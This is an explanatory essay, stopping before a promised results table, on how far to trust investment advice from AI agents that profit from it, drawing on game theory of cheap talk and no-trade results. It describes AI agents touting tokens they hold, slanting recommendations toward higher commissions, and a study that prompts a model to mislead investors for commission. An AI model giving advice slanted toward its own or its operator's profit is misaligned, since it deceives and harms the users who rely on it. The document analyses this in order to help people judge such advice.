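# When to believe advice from an AI agent that could profit by acting on it

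## What does it mean for an AI agent to profit from its own advice?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. Some agents now hold assets and trade, or work for companies that do, and some of these agents also publish forecasts and recommend investments. Economists have long studied people in this position. The person who knows most about an asset often stands to gain from what others believe about it, so the others have to decide how much to discount that person's advice.

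Suppose an agent has a crypto wallet containing 10,000 units of a digital token that it bought at $1.00 each. It tells its readers that the token will rise, enough of them buy to push the price to $1.20, and the agent sells for a profit of about $2,000. The forecast may have been sincere. The agent may have found out something good about the token, bought some, and then reported what it had found. But it would have made the same profit if it had invented the forecast, and readers couldn't tell the difference from the message alone.

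The agent here is the *adviser* and the reader is the *follower* (game theorists say sender and receiver). The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent and may take its gains. The 10,000 tokens give the adviser a *stake*, which is anything that makes the adviser or its operator gain or lose depending on what the follower does or believes. This case resembles real ones. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions Terminal of Truths, an agent whose promotion of a token in its own wallet raised the value to over $1 million.

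### What agents can do with money

In 2026, large brokers and exchanges opened their accounts to agents. In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect outside agents to a separate account for trading stocks and to a virtual credit card with a spending limit. By late September, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. It then announced agents inside its own app, which by default need the customer's approval for each trade. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), these agents will reach millions of users, who can pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

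Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar move in June by letting agents trade crypto and derivatives from a user's account. It plans to add stocks and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Agents can also spend money. Circle's *Agent Wallets* let an agent use a dollar-pegged token to buy data, book flights or pay another agent, within limits the user sets.

Spending caps and separate accounts limit how much an agent can lose, but they don't affect the advice it gives. An approval button offers little protection if bad advice leads someone to press it. Robinhood tells customers that it does not supervise or audit the outside agents they connect. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) draws on surveys in which around half of respondents report using language models for financial advice, though presumably most of that advice comes from chatbots that own nothing they recommend.

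An agent that trades only its follower's account has no position apart from the follower's. A conflict of interest arises when the agent trades somebody else's money, or when somebody else earns from the follower's trade.

### Four kinds of stake

The most direct way for an adviser to profit from a follower is to take the other side of the trade. Suppose the adviser thinks a token is worth 90 cents, recommends it at $1.20, and sells the follower its own tokens at that price. If the adviser is right about the value, it gains 30 cents on each token and the follower loses the same amount.

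In the opening case, the adviser *trades first* and gains when its followers move the price. The followers may buy from someone other than the adviser, and they don't necessarily lose money. If the token turns out to be worth $1.50, an adviser that bought at $1.00 and followers who bought at $1.10 all profit. The adviser has an advantage over other traders because it knows what its followers are about to do, since it is about to tell them to do it.

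Such foreknowledge can be valuable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Fábrega and colleagues on algorithms that invest for many people at once. Outsiders can copy a public strategy, or "sandwich" its orders by buying just before them and selling just after. Keeping the strategy secret lets insiders who know which trades are coming take the value instead. Fábrega and colleagues proved that this tradeoff exists in two theoretical models and tested it in simulations on real blockchain data. They studied trades rather than advice, but a recommendation with a large following also produces a batch of trades that one party can foresee.

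An adviser can earn a *commission* without holding a position. Coinbase also offers its own AI adviser, Coinbase Advisor, through a registered firm called Coinbase Advisors, which charges no advisory fee. In its *Form CRS* (2026), a summary for retail clients, the firm discloses that affiliated companies may earn revenue from clients' trades and share it, which gives the firm an incentive to steer clients toward those companies. Turner, in *Coinbase Launches AI Investment Adviser in Major Test for Financial Regulation*, quotes a further disclosure that companies in the group typically earn something when users act on a recommendation, and may earn more on some products than on others. Commissions that vary in this way tilt advice toward particular products, not just toward trading in general. Turner also reports that the advisory firm says it takes no transaction-based pay itself, but someone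 following the advice has little reason to care which company in the group receives the money.

Conflicts of interest in automated advice predate language models. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how robo-advisers, which are automated portfolio services, often earn money from affiliated funds and from "cash sweeps" that hold customers' idle cash at below-market interest. The commission can also come from an advertiser. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) warns that a chatbot could put an advertiser's interest ahead of the user's without the user knowing.

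The strangest stake is a *bet on an outcome that the forecast can change*. Imagine an adviser that holds a contract paying $1 if a small bank loses a tenth of its deposits this quarter. It forecasts that the bank will, depositors read the forecast, and enough of them withdraw their money. The adviser collects, and its forecast was accurate. With the other stakes, people eventually find out if a forecast was false, but here publishing the forecast helps make it true. Opportunities for such bets are growing. Coinbase has plans for prediction markets, and Robinhood intends to offer contracts on key company metrics.

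### Whether the agent wants the money

The argument applies whenever the prospect of profit affects which messages a language model produces, even if the model isn't greedy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat alone doesn't meet this definition, because it would behave the same way if its heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do meet it, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring. The matching test for an adviser is to change who pays what and see whether the advice changes, once everyone who trains, instructs and designs the system has had time to respond.

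Profit can influence an AI agent's advice through training. If a developer rewards a model for the fees its recommendations bring in, training will strengthen whatever phrasing sells. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained model with frozen weights generally does not adapt any further, so the training process, rather than the model, counts as the agent. A frozen model could therefore keep pushing the product that paid the highest commission last year, even after that commission has ended.

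A sentence of instructions can also give an AI agent a stake in its advice. In an experiment in *The Point of No Return* (2026), the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) describes the model as a self-interested financial adviser whose goal is to maximize commissions. Each month the adviser recommends one investment, and the investor either follows the recommendation or pays for a second opinion, in which case the adviser earns nothing. The experimenters label a recommendation deceptive when it is for the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. The model has no bank account and the commissions are only numbers in a simulation, so its stake comes entirely from the prompt.

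The operator's design choices are harder to see. Suppose a company tries two versions of a prompt, neither of which mentions money, and keeps the one that produces more trading revenue. After a few rounds, the advice favors trading, even though nobody told the model to favor it and the model has no information about the fees. An agent can also have a financial stake that doesn't affect its advice, if nothing in its training, instructions or design responds to what is in its wallet. People who follow an agent's advice can rarely check which case applies.

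An agent's own wallet often doesn't show who stands to profit from its advice, or how much. A wallet lets an agent transact without a person approving each step, but the operator can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. Allen and colleagues therefore list as a misconception the claim, sometimes made by companies that sell "agentic wallets", that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Circle's customers keep custody of the funds, and the agent never sees the keys. The gains ordinarily belong to a person or company, which may have many other holdings. For example, an agent with an empty wallet can work for a fund that holds a million of the tokens the agent recommends.

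*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes the same structure in a regulated business. The wealth manager owes the client loyalty and also writes the AI system's objective. The system can therefore follow its objective faithfully and still serve the client badly, because the manager introduced the conflict of interest when writing that objective.

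Marino and Juels argue that there may be no way to identify or switch off an agent that operates under a pseudonym or runs on a decentralized network. Allen and colleagues raise the related legal question of who the operator is when an agent funds and deploys services on its own. For agents like these, the wallet may be the only stake an outsider can find.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

*Private information* is relevant knowledge that the adviser has and the follower lacks. For example, an adviser that has read a token's code may know that the issuer can create unlimited new units, while the follower has seen only the price.

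An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own, with beliefs that fit those strategies. Suppose half of new tokens are sound and half are worthless, and only the adviser can tell which. A follower gains $10 by buying a sound token and loses $20 by buying a worthless one. The adviser earns $1 whenever the follower buys. Honest advice and a trusting follower are not an equilibrium, because the adviser could earn more by recommending the worthless tokens too. In one equilibrium, the adviser recommends every token and the follower never buys, whatever the message. Because the adviser recommends everything, a recommended token still has a one-half chance of being sound, so buying would lose the follower $5 on average (half of $10 minus half of $20). The adviser can't gain by changing its messages, because the follower ignores them. Both do poorly, since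 the follower misses every sound token and the adviser earns nothing.

In that example, both parties put the chance at one half before the adviser looked at the token. The example therefore assumes a *common prior*, meaning that all parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. If the follower had started out convinced that nine tokens in ten are worthless, the two might still disagree after sharing everything they knew.

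A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may not know that the others know. Announcing it to the whole room makes it common knowledge. An adviser's holdings can also be known without being common knowledge. A follower may have found the adviser's wallet while the adviser still assumes the follower doesn't know about the holdings, so the two are in effect reasoning about different games.

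Messages also differ in how much reason they give the follower to believe them. "This token will rise" is *cheap talk* because it costs nothing to send, commits the adviser to nothing, and can't be checked when the follower receives it. A *costly signal* is an action that shows what the adviser knows because it would cost a dishonest or ignorant adviser more. Locking up one's own tokens for a year is an example, since the adviser loses most if the token is about to collapse. *Checkable evidence* is something the follower can verify directly, such as the public record of what a wallet holds. It proves only what it covers, so the record of one wallet does not rule out a second one. Similarly, Allen and colleagues note that the tools that feed web data to blockchain programs can guarantee that a figure came from a given website but not that the website is right.

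### Honest advisers can be wrong

Dishonesty and incompetence can produce the same bad forecast. An adviser that says a token has a 70% chance of rising may believe that and be badly calibrated, or it may believe the chance is 40% and overstate it because it is selling the token.

There is plenty of evidence of bad advice that can be explained without the adviser having a stake in it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines what happens when one person answers a question about risk tolerance twice. People's answers vary from day to day, so an adviser that ties the portfolio tightly to the answer can give the same person very different recommendations on two different days. A human adviser who did this would have the same problem. *AI Financial Advice* finds that models' recommendations depart from life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest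 as they age. The advice also varies with the user's gender and financial literacy, partly because users write different prompts and partly because the models respond differently to otherwise identical prompts.

One product can have both problems. According to Turner, Coinbase discloses that Coinbase Advisor may not take account of a user's debts, pension or outside bank accounts. The same group earns money when the user trades.

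Asking the adviser again helps against random error, because the errors partly cancel, but it doesn't help against slant or an honest mistake that the adviser makes every time. Changing the adviser's stake would distinguish these two. If the adviser swapped a *long* position, which gains when the price rises, for a *short* one, which gains when it falls, and the evidence stayed the same, a slanted forecast would change but an honest mistake would not.

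## Why would an agent with valuable information share it?

An adviser with a good tip could trade on it and keep quiet. A person who hears that a token is about to rise may therefore conclude that the adviser doesn't believe it. Private information seems most valuable to someone who exploits it alone, and Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo (2026), in *Revealing information*, suspect that this intuition explains why research on financial markets has mostly ignored the possibility that traders share information.

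An agent's willingness to trade reveals some of what it knows. This makes it harder for a well-informed agent to find somebody to trade with at a good price, which the objection assumes it can do.

### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with a common prior and update their beliefs on different information. He proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

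Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking that every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, since 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They then have to keep exchanging revised numbers, which the theorem implies will eventually match.

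To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is 2/3. Then there is a set of possible situations, P, that both people know they are in, and the first person would arrive at 2/3 in every one of them. The probability of the event given only P is an average of the probabilities the first person would reach across everything they might have seen. These are all 2/3, so the average is too. The same reasoning shows that the probability given P equals the second person's number. With a common prior there is only one probability given P, so the two numbers are the same.

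Aumann notes that when two people tell each other their probabilities, those probabilities become common knowledge only if the two trust each other. This matters for advice because an adviser that profits when followers believe the probability is 70% can announce 70% whatever it thinks, keeping its real probability private.

The common prior is also open to doubt. Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, though this may be because each suspects the other of systematic errors. Updating by Bayes' rule also requires some idea of how likely the source was to send each message in each situation, and few people have that for a black-box recommendation. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) models people who instead accept the content of a message and move to the nearest belief that fits it. Several measures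 of "nearest" agree with Bayes' rule in ordinary cases but give different answers in others. Two people can therefore share a prior, accept the same statement (say, that one scenario is at least twice as likely as another), and still end up with different beliefs.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, extended this reasoning from beliefs to trades. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

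- All traders are risk-averse, or at least don't enjoy risk for its own sake.
- Before any private information arrives, the traders have already made every deal that would help one of them without hurting another.
- The traders agree on how to interpret information, meaning how likely each signal would be in each situation that affects payoffs. They may disagree about how likely the situations themselves are.
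- When somebody proposes a new trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to accept it.

Under these assumptions, every trader is indifferent between the new trade and no trade. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some traders, having seen their signals, all want to make a trade, that at least one of them strictly gains from it, and that all this is common knowledge. Before the signals arrived, they could have signed a contract to make this trade if this situation arose and to do nothing otherwise. At least one of them would have expected to gain from the contract, and none would have expected to lose. But by assumption they had already made every such deal, so no such trade can exist.

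Two people can each know that the other will accept a bet and still both want to make it. In an example from the paper, two people consider an even-money bet. Each has a private clue that puts their own chance of winning at two in three, so both are inclined to accept, and each knows that the other will. But the second person would certainly refuse on some other clues, and the first can work out from this that some further acceptances would be bad bets. Ruling those out makes others bad bets in turn. When the reasoning ends, both still accept in only one case, where the true odds are even. Even slight risk aversion is then enough to stop the bet. The economist Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

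Milgrom and Stokey argue that a trader with new information is never too small to move the market, because any attempt to use the information puts it into the price. They were replying to earlier economists, who had argued that a single trader is too small to have this effect and can therefore speculate on private information at almost unchanged prices.

### An offer to sell at 50

Suppose an asset will be worth 0 or 100, with equal odds, and an agent has a signal that is right 80% of the time. The asset is worth 80 on average after a good signal and 20 after a bad one. The agent owns the asset and offers to sell it for 50.

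If the agent has no other reason to sell, it makes this offer only after a bad signal. A buyer who understands this infers that the asset is worth 20 and refuses. Haggling doesn't help, because at any price between 20 and 80 the agent still sells only after a bad signal, so the buyer will never pay more than 20. At a price above 80 the agent would sell after either signal, but the asset would then be worth only 50 on average, so the buyer would refuse. The agent therefore can't earn anything from its information by trading with this buyer.

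Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. A better-informed party disproportionately offers deals that are bad for whoever accepts them. The same problem arises when the agent is the buyer. If the agent offers to buy at 50 only after a good signal, the owner should infer that the asset is worth 80 and keep it.

Now let the agent need cash half the time, and suppose that when it does, it sells whatever its signal. There are four equally likely cases:

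| | Good signal (worth 80) | Bad signal (worth 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs cash | Sells | Sells |
| Doesn't need cash | Keeps | Sells |

An offer rules out only one of the four cases. The asset's average value in the other three is (80 + 20 + 20)/3 = 40, so a buyer who pays 40 breaks even on average. The offer still lowers the asset's expected value from 50 to 40, but this no longer prevents every trade.

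An agent that sells because it needs cash receives 40 for an asset worth 50 on average, so it expects to lose 10. An agent that sells only because of a bad signal gains 20, since it receives 40 for an asset worth 20. If the agent needed cash only one time in ten, an offer to sell would imply a value of about 25. An agent with a good signal might then go without the cash rather than sell, in which case an offer would imply an even lower value.

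### What breaks the theorem

People do trade, so at least one of the assumptions must often fail. A need for cash or insurance breaks the second, because it creates a new deal that helps both sides. For example, a farmer can gain from selling part of a crop before harvest at slightly less than its expected value, because the sale reduces the farmer's risk. The buyer can profit even if the farmer knows more about the crop, provided the price accounts for that.

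*Noise traders* buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, or out of confusion. On average, they lose money to informed traders. They also make informed traders harder to identify, because nobody can be sure whether an order comes from someone with news.

Different priors can also produce trade. If one trader has always been more optimistic about a token than another, they can bet on that difference before any news arrives. But once they have done so, news gives them no further reason to trade as long as they agree on what it means. The theorem no longer applies when traders disagree about how to read the evidence. For example, one trader may think that a surge in a token's user numbers shows real demand, while another thinks the issuer is faking accounts.

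The theorem also leaves a puzzle, which Milgrom and Stokey raise at the end of their paper. If nobody can profit from private information, why does anyone gather it? Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, had argued that traders must earn a return for gathering it. In their model, a trader can pay to learn something about an asset's return or can watch the price for free. Those who pay move the price when they trade, so the others learn from it. If the price revealed everything, paying would bring no advantage and people would stop. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and paying would be worthwhile. So without noise to keep the price from revealing everything, the model has no equilibrium, provided the information is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it.

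Random changes in the supply of the asset add noise to the price, so it reveals only part of what informed traders know. People then pay for information until the advantage just covers the cost. In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solve in full, the standard deviation of the return is e^(ac) times as large for someone who sees only the price as for someone who bought the information, where *a* is risk aversion and *c* is the cost of the information. If *ac* is 0.1, the difference is about 10%. As information gets cheaper, watching the price becomes nearly as good as buying the information.

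This weakens the everyday objection but doesn't remove it. Trading on information without sharing it can be profitable in a real market, but competition keeps the profit close to the cost of the research, at least for an agent with no special advantage over other traders, so such an agent loses little by publishing.

Better AI may reduce that profit further. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) distinguishes an investor who visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders from one who uses a powerful model to find a pattern in public reports. Competitors with similar models can find the same pattern, and their trades move the price to reflect it. In simulated markets of trained neural networks, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as more traders adopted one. So an agent whose advantage comes from analyzing public records may have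 little to lose by sharing its analysis, while one that has discovered a new fact has more reason to keep quiet.

### Verifiable information and limited computing power

Two 2025 papers revisit the no-trade result in ways relevant to AI agents. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks what traders would have to know for trade to still be impossible. In this paper, *common-knowledge trade* means that the traders' expected values for a security differ and that these values are common knowledge.

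The key condition depends on the situations that some trader considers possible, or thinks another trader might consider possible, and so on. A security is *threshold verifiable* if its value is the same in all of these situations, or if there is some number x and some trader who would know in one of them that the value is below x and in another that it is above x. The theorem is that a security is threshold verifiable if and only if no set of priors allows a common-knowledge trade in it. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the security pays a different amount in every possible state of the world.

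To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose an oil expert's tests could show that a well is worth less or more than $1 million. The expert's estimate must differ between those two cases, whatever the expert's prior. Since both cases are still possible, the estimate can't be common knowledge, so a disagreement about it can't be either. The 80% signal in the earlier example isn't strong enough to guarantee different estimates for every prior, because after either signal the asset could still be worth 0 or 100.

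Pooled knowledge isn't enough to prevent trade either. Galanis describes two traders who could work out a security's exact value by combining what they know, but who trade because their different priors lead one to value it at −1/3 and the other at 1/3. Both know that their valuations differ in this way. The theorem also applies only to a single moment. If a trader who would recognize the highest possible value names a lower estimate, this may reveal that the highest value hasn't occurred. The condition can then fail for the remaining situations, making trade possible.

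Galanis applies the result to oracles, the services that report outside facts to blockchain programs. Users of a public blockchain go by pseudonyms, so an oracle can bet on a fact it is about to report. If everyone knows this might be happening, they have reason to stay out of the market. An AI agent that supplied the data and also traded would create the same problem.

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, study limits on computing power in a setting without private information. Two players each commit to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and the length of the repeating pattern represents the player's computing power. Both lengths grow without limit, while the difference between them becomes negligible relative to their size. Their main theorem is that such players can reach a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some stage onward,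 their pattern lengths are never equal. Reaching an equilibrium here means that any gain from switching strategies shrinks to zero as the patterns grow.

Li and Deng illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If both players repeat patterns of the same length, the player who is winning half the time or less could switch to a pattern that wins every round. If the lengths are 100 and 101, for example, every move in one pattern eventually meets every move in the other, so neither player can choose a pattern that always wins. A second theorem covers players who can also use patterns shorter than their maximum. In Matching Pennies, one of these players can always gain at least a third of a win per round by switching patterns, however powerful they both are.

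The paper calls its result an inversion of the no-trade theorem because being identical, rather than different, keeps the agents from reaching an equilibrium. But "trade" in this model means only that they don't reach one. They exchange no asset and have no private information, so the result gives a buyer no reason to be less wary when an AI agent offers to sell something at 50.

### Offers and tips

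When an agent offers to trade with the follower, the offer is evidence that the deal is bad for the follower, because the agent loses whatever the follower gains on the asset's value. If the agent instead recommends trading with someone else, its willingness to share the tip doesn't by itself imply that the deal is bad, because the agent isn't taking the other side.

The value a tip implies depends on who sends tips like it. Suppose the asset trades at 50 and an adviser with the 80% signal publishes "buy". If the adviser says this only after a good signal, the asset is worth 80. If the adviser says it after either signal, the tip contains no information and the asset is worth 50. If the adviser already owns the asset and says "buy" only when a bad signal makes it want to sell, the asset is worth 20. When half of all advisers report their signals honestly and half always publish "buy", the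 tip implies a value of (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60. A follower who can't tell the two groups apart should still buy at 50, but not at 70.

An adviser's tip to buy can be a disguised offer to sell. A follower who buys on an exchange usually doesn't know who is selling, and the seller may be the adviser or its operator. If so, the follower should discount the tip as much as they would an open offer.

A true tip can also arrive too late. Milgrom and Stokey prove that in their model, once prices have adjusted, a trader can learn so much from the change in prices that it can ignore its own private signal. Real prices are less informative, but a follower who reads an honest "buy" after the price has risen from 50 to 80 has nothing left to gain.

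### Honest reasons to share

*Lack of capital* is the simplest reason. An agent with $1,000 and a good signal can buy 20 units at $50 each and expect to make $600. If 500 subscribers each pay $20 for its research, it earns $10,000. Borrowing to make a larger bet would be dangerous, because the signal is wrong one time in five and the asset would then be worth nothing. An agent's user may also set a spending limit, so the agent may know about more opportunities than it can pay for.

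*Fees* are an honest reason to share information when they don't depend on what the adviser recommends. But information is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this argument to language models. This problem may be why advisers sell subscriptions instead of single tips, and why some give tips away as samples. A free tip isn't suspicious just because it is free. Fees explain why an adviser gives advice, but they don't show that the advice is good, because an adviser that knows nothing would also like to collect them.

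Sharing can also *hold back competitors*. In the model that Allmis and colleagues study, several large traders push up an asset's price as they buy, and one of them learns what the asset is worth. In a simple case, there are two traders, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. The informed trader knows that the asset is worth $15 more than its starting price. Without that information, the other trader will buy 10 units. If the informed trader keeps quiet, its best option is to buy 2.5 units at a profit of $2.50 each, for a total of $6.25. If it shares the information, the other trader cuts back, both buy 5 units, and each makes $25.

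If the asset is instead worth $60 more than its starting price, the informed trader earns $625 by staying silent and $400 by sharing, so it stays silent. Allmis and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the informed trader shares moderate news and conceals news that is very good or very bad. The everyday objection is therefore strongest against tips about extreme news from an agent that has the money to act on them. The model lets the trader stay silent but not lie. A trader that could lie would want to make the asset sound worse than it is, so that its competitors would buy less.

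Finally, the agent may have *already taken its position*, like the agent with the 10,000 tokens. Once it has bought as much as it wants or can afford, it no longer benefits from secrecy, and it gains if others learn the truth and the price rises sooner.

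## How much can unverifiable advice tell us when the adviser wants something else?

An adviser can have reason to share what it knows honestly even when its interests differ from the follower's. For example, a follower may be deciding what fraction of their savings to put into a fund. The adviser knows which fraction is best for them, but its operator earns a fee on every dollar invested. The adviser therefore wants them to invest somewhat more, though not everything, because clients who lose heavily take their money elsewhere. Both want a larger investment when the fund is good and a smaller one when it is bad, but they disagree about the amount.

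Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey through cheap talk when its interests differ from the follower's. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. As their interests diverge, the ranges become fewer and wider, until the advice contains no information.

### Why exact advice fails

In the simplest version of the model, the best action for the follower is a number x between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The adviser learns x and sends a message, and the follower then chooses an action a. Their payoffs are:

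- Follower: −(a − x)²
- Adviser: −(a − x − b)²

The follower does best by choosing x, but the adviser wants the follower to choose x + b, where b is the adviser's *bias*. Both sides know the rules and b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action chosen and the one it wants. The follower's best response to a message is therefore the average of x over all the cases where the adviser would send that message.

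If the adviser's bias is 0.12 and the follower believes any number it reports, then when x is 0.40, the adviser reports 0.52 and gets exactly the action it wants. A follower who expects this subtracts 0.12, so the adviser reports 0.64 instead. The follower then learns to subtract 0.24, the adviser raises its report again, and the process never settles. A different way of encoding x wouldn't help, because if the follower could work out x exactly from every message, an adviser that had learned x was 0.40 would send the message meant for 0.52.

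This argument depends on the adviser being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives an example in which x can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an adviser that knows x is 0 will claim it is 1/4, because the resulting action is then 1/16 away from the one the adviser prefers instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would overshoot the adviser's preferred action by more than the truth would undershoot it, so full honesty is an equilibrium. Honesty is easier to sustain when the gaps between possible values of x are large compared with the bias.

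### How vague advice stays honest

When x can take any value from 0 to 1, the adviser can still honestly report which range x is in. It could send "low" when x is below some boundary t and "high" when x is above it. The follower responds with the middle of the range, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high".

This is an equilibrium only if an adviser whose x is exactly t is indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", an adviser whose x was slightly below t would too, so t could not be the boundary. The action that the adviser at t wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the follower's two possible actions, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

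With a bias of 0.12, the adviser wants an action 0.12 above the true value, x. The boundary between "low" and "high" is at 0.26, and the follower chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". If x is 0.26, the adviser wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent between the two messages. If x is 0.20, it wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it says "low". If x is 0.30, it wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it says "high". The adviser doesn't exaggerate when x is below the boundary because it could only do so by saying "high", which would raise the follower's action too far.

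The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more than two intervals. If the interval below a boundary t has length p and the one above has length q, the follower's actions are t − p/2 and t + q/2, and their midpoint is t + (q − p)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives q − p = 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Advice is therefore vaguest at the end of the scale toward which the adviser wants to push the follower. In the example, "low" narrows x down to about a quarter of the scale, while "high" leaves almost three quarters of it.

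This rule limits the number of intervals. If there are N of them and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is

N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals. A bias of 0.12 gives 1.60, which rounds up to two.

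At a bias of 0.24, the "low" message covers only the bottom 2% of the scale, and at 0.25 it disappears. At that bias or higher, cheap talk conveys nothing, even though both sides still want a higher action when x is higher.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof.

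A bias can also come from what the two parties own. In an example from Antić and Persico's *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, an adviser and a follower both hold shares in a venture, and the follower decides how much capital to invest in it. Whoever holds more shares bears more of the risk. If the two are equally averse to risk and the adviser holds twice as many shares, it wants half as much capital invested as the follower does, so it has a reason to make the venture sound worse than it is. If they hold the same number of shares, they have no conflict. Antić and Persico also show that, under certain conditions, people who can buy shares openly in a competitive market before the adviser learns anything will end up with holdings that remove the conflict. Secret purchases weaken the incentives to reach such holdings.

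### Babbling

Whatever the adviser's bias, there is an equilibrium in which messages contain no information, which economists call *babbling*. The token adviser that recommends everything to a follower who never buys is an example, and the same reasoning applies here if the follower ignores every message and chooses 0.5. An adviser can't end a babbling equilibrium by sending a different message, because the follower will ignore that one too.

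A bias small enough to allow an equilibrium with four intervals also allows equilibria with three, two or one. Both sides do better on average with more intervals. With a bias of 0.12, the follower's average squared error is 0.083 with one interval (babbling) and 0.035 with two. The adviser's average loss is always the follower's plus the square of the bias, so it falls by the same amount.

The adviser's bias doesn't shift the follower's average action in any of these equilibria. In the two-interval example, the follower chooses 0.13 in 26% of cases and 0.63 in the other 74%, which averages 0.5, the same as the average of x. Because the follower allows for the bias, the bias only makes the advice less precise. The adviser would gain if it could prove that its reports were exact.

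Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the most informative equilibrium. An adviser that wants high actions has little reason to pretend that x is as low as possible, so a confession that x is 0 ought to be believable. Under babbling, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 and an x of 0 wants the action 0.12 but gets 0.5, so it would rather confess and get 0, which is closer. With two intervals it gets 0.13, so it prefers not to confess. Sobel (2007) explains in *Cheap Talk* that only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test in games like this one. But the argument is about which equilibrium is plausible, and people who have already stopped listening to an adviser may not hear the confession.

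### Recommending one product over another

Sobel also points out that an adviser cannot convey any information if it wants the same action whatever the truth is, because it will always send whichever message best produces that action. This applies to an agent that wants its followers to buy as much of a token as possible, whether the token is good or bad.

The adviser can be more credible when it has two products to sell. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a buyer's values for two goods are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer can take one good or neither, and the seller only wants a sale. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because praising one good means disparaging the other.

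Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, built a similar game and tested it on students. One of two products, A and B, is worth $10 to the follower and the other is worth nothing. Only the adviser knows which. The follower can instead take an outside option worth anywhere from $0 to $10. Only the follower knows its value, and the adviser earns nothing if the follower takes it.

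When the adviser earns $8 from either sale, honesty is an equilibrium. Without advice, each product is worth $5 on average, so the follower buys only when the outside option is worth less than $5, which is half the time. With an honest recommendation, the recommended product is worth $10, and the follower always buys. The adviser benefits from the sale but earns the same from either product, so it has no reason to name the worse one.

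If the adviser earns more on A, the follower should discount recommendations for A. Suppose the commissions are $10 for A and $8 for B. If followers believed every recommendation, the adviser would always recommend A. In equilibrium, it recommends A whenever A is better and also in a quarter of the cases where B is better. A recommendation for A is then right 80% of the time, which makes the product worth $8 on average, so followers accept it 80% of the time. The adviser therefore earns an average of $8 from recommending A and a guaranteed $8 from recommending B, so it has no reason to lie more often.

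When A pays twice as much as B, this balance requires followers to accept A only half the time. They would buy that often without any advice, so cheap talk between purely self-interested parties conveys nothing. Chung and Harbaugh used this two-to-one ratio in their experiment, so any useful advice had to come from something outside the basic model, such as a reluctance to lie.

The experiment had 80 participants in four sessions. Half played advisers and half played followers, with new partners each round. The table gives results from the last five rounds under each set of incentives. The false recommendation rates are shares of the cases in which the other product was better.

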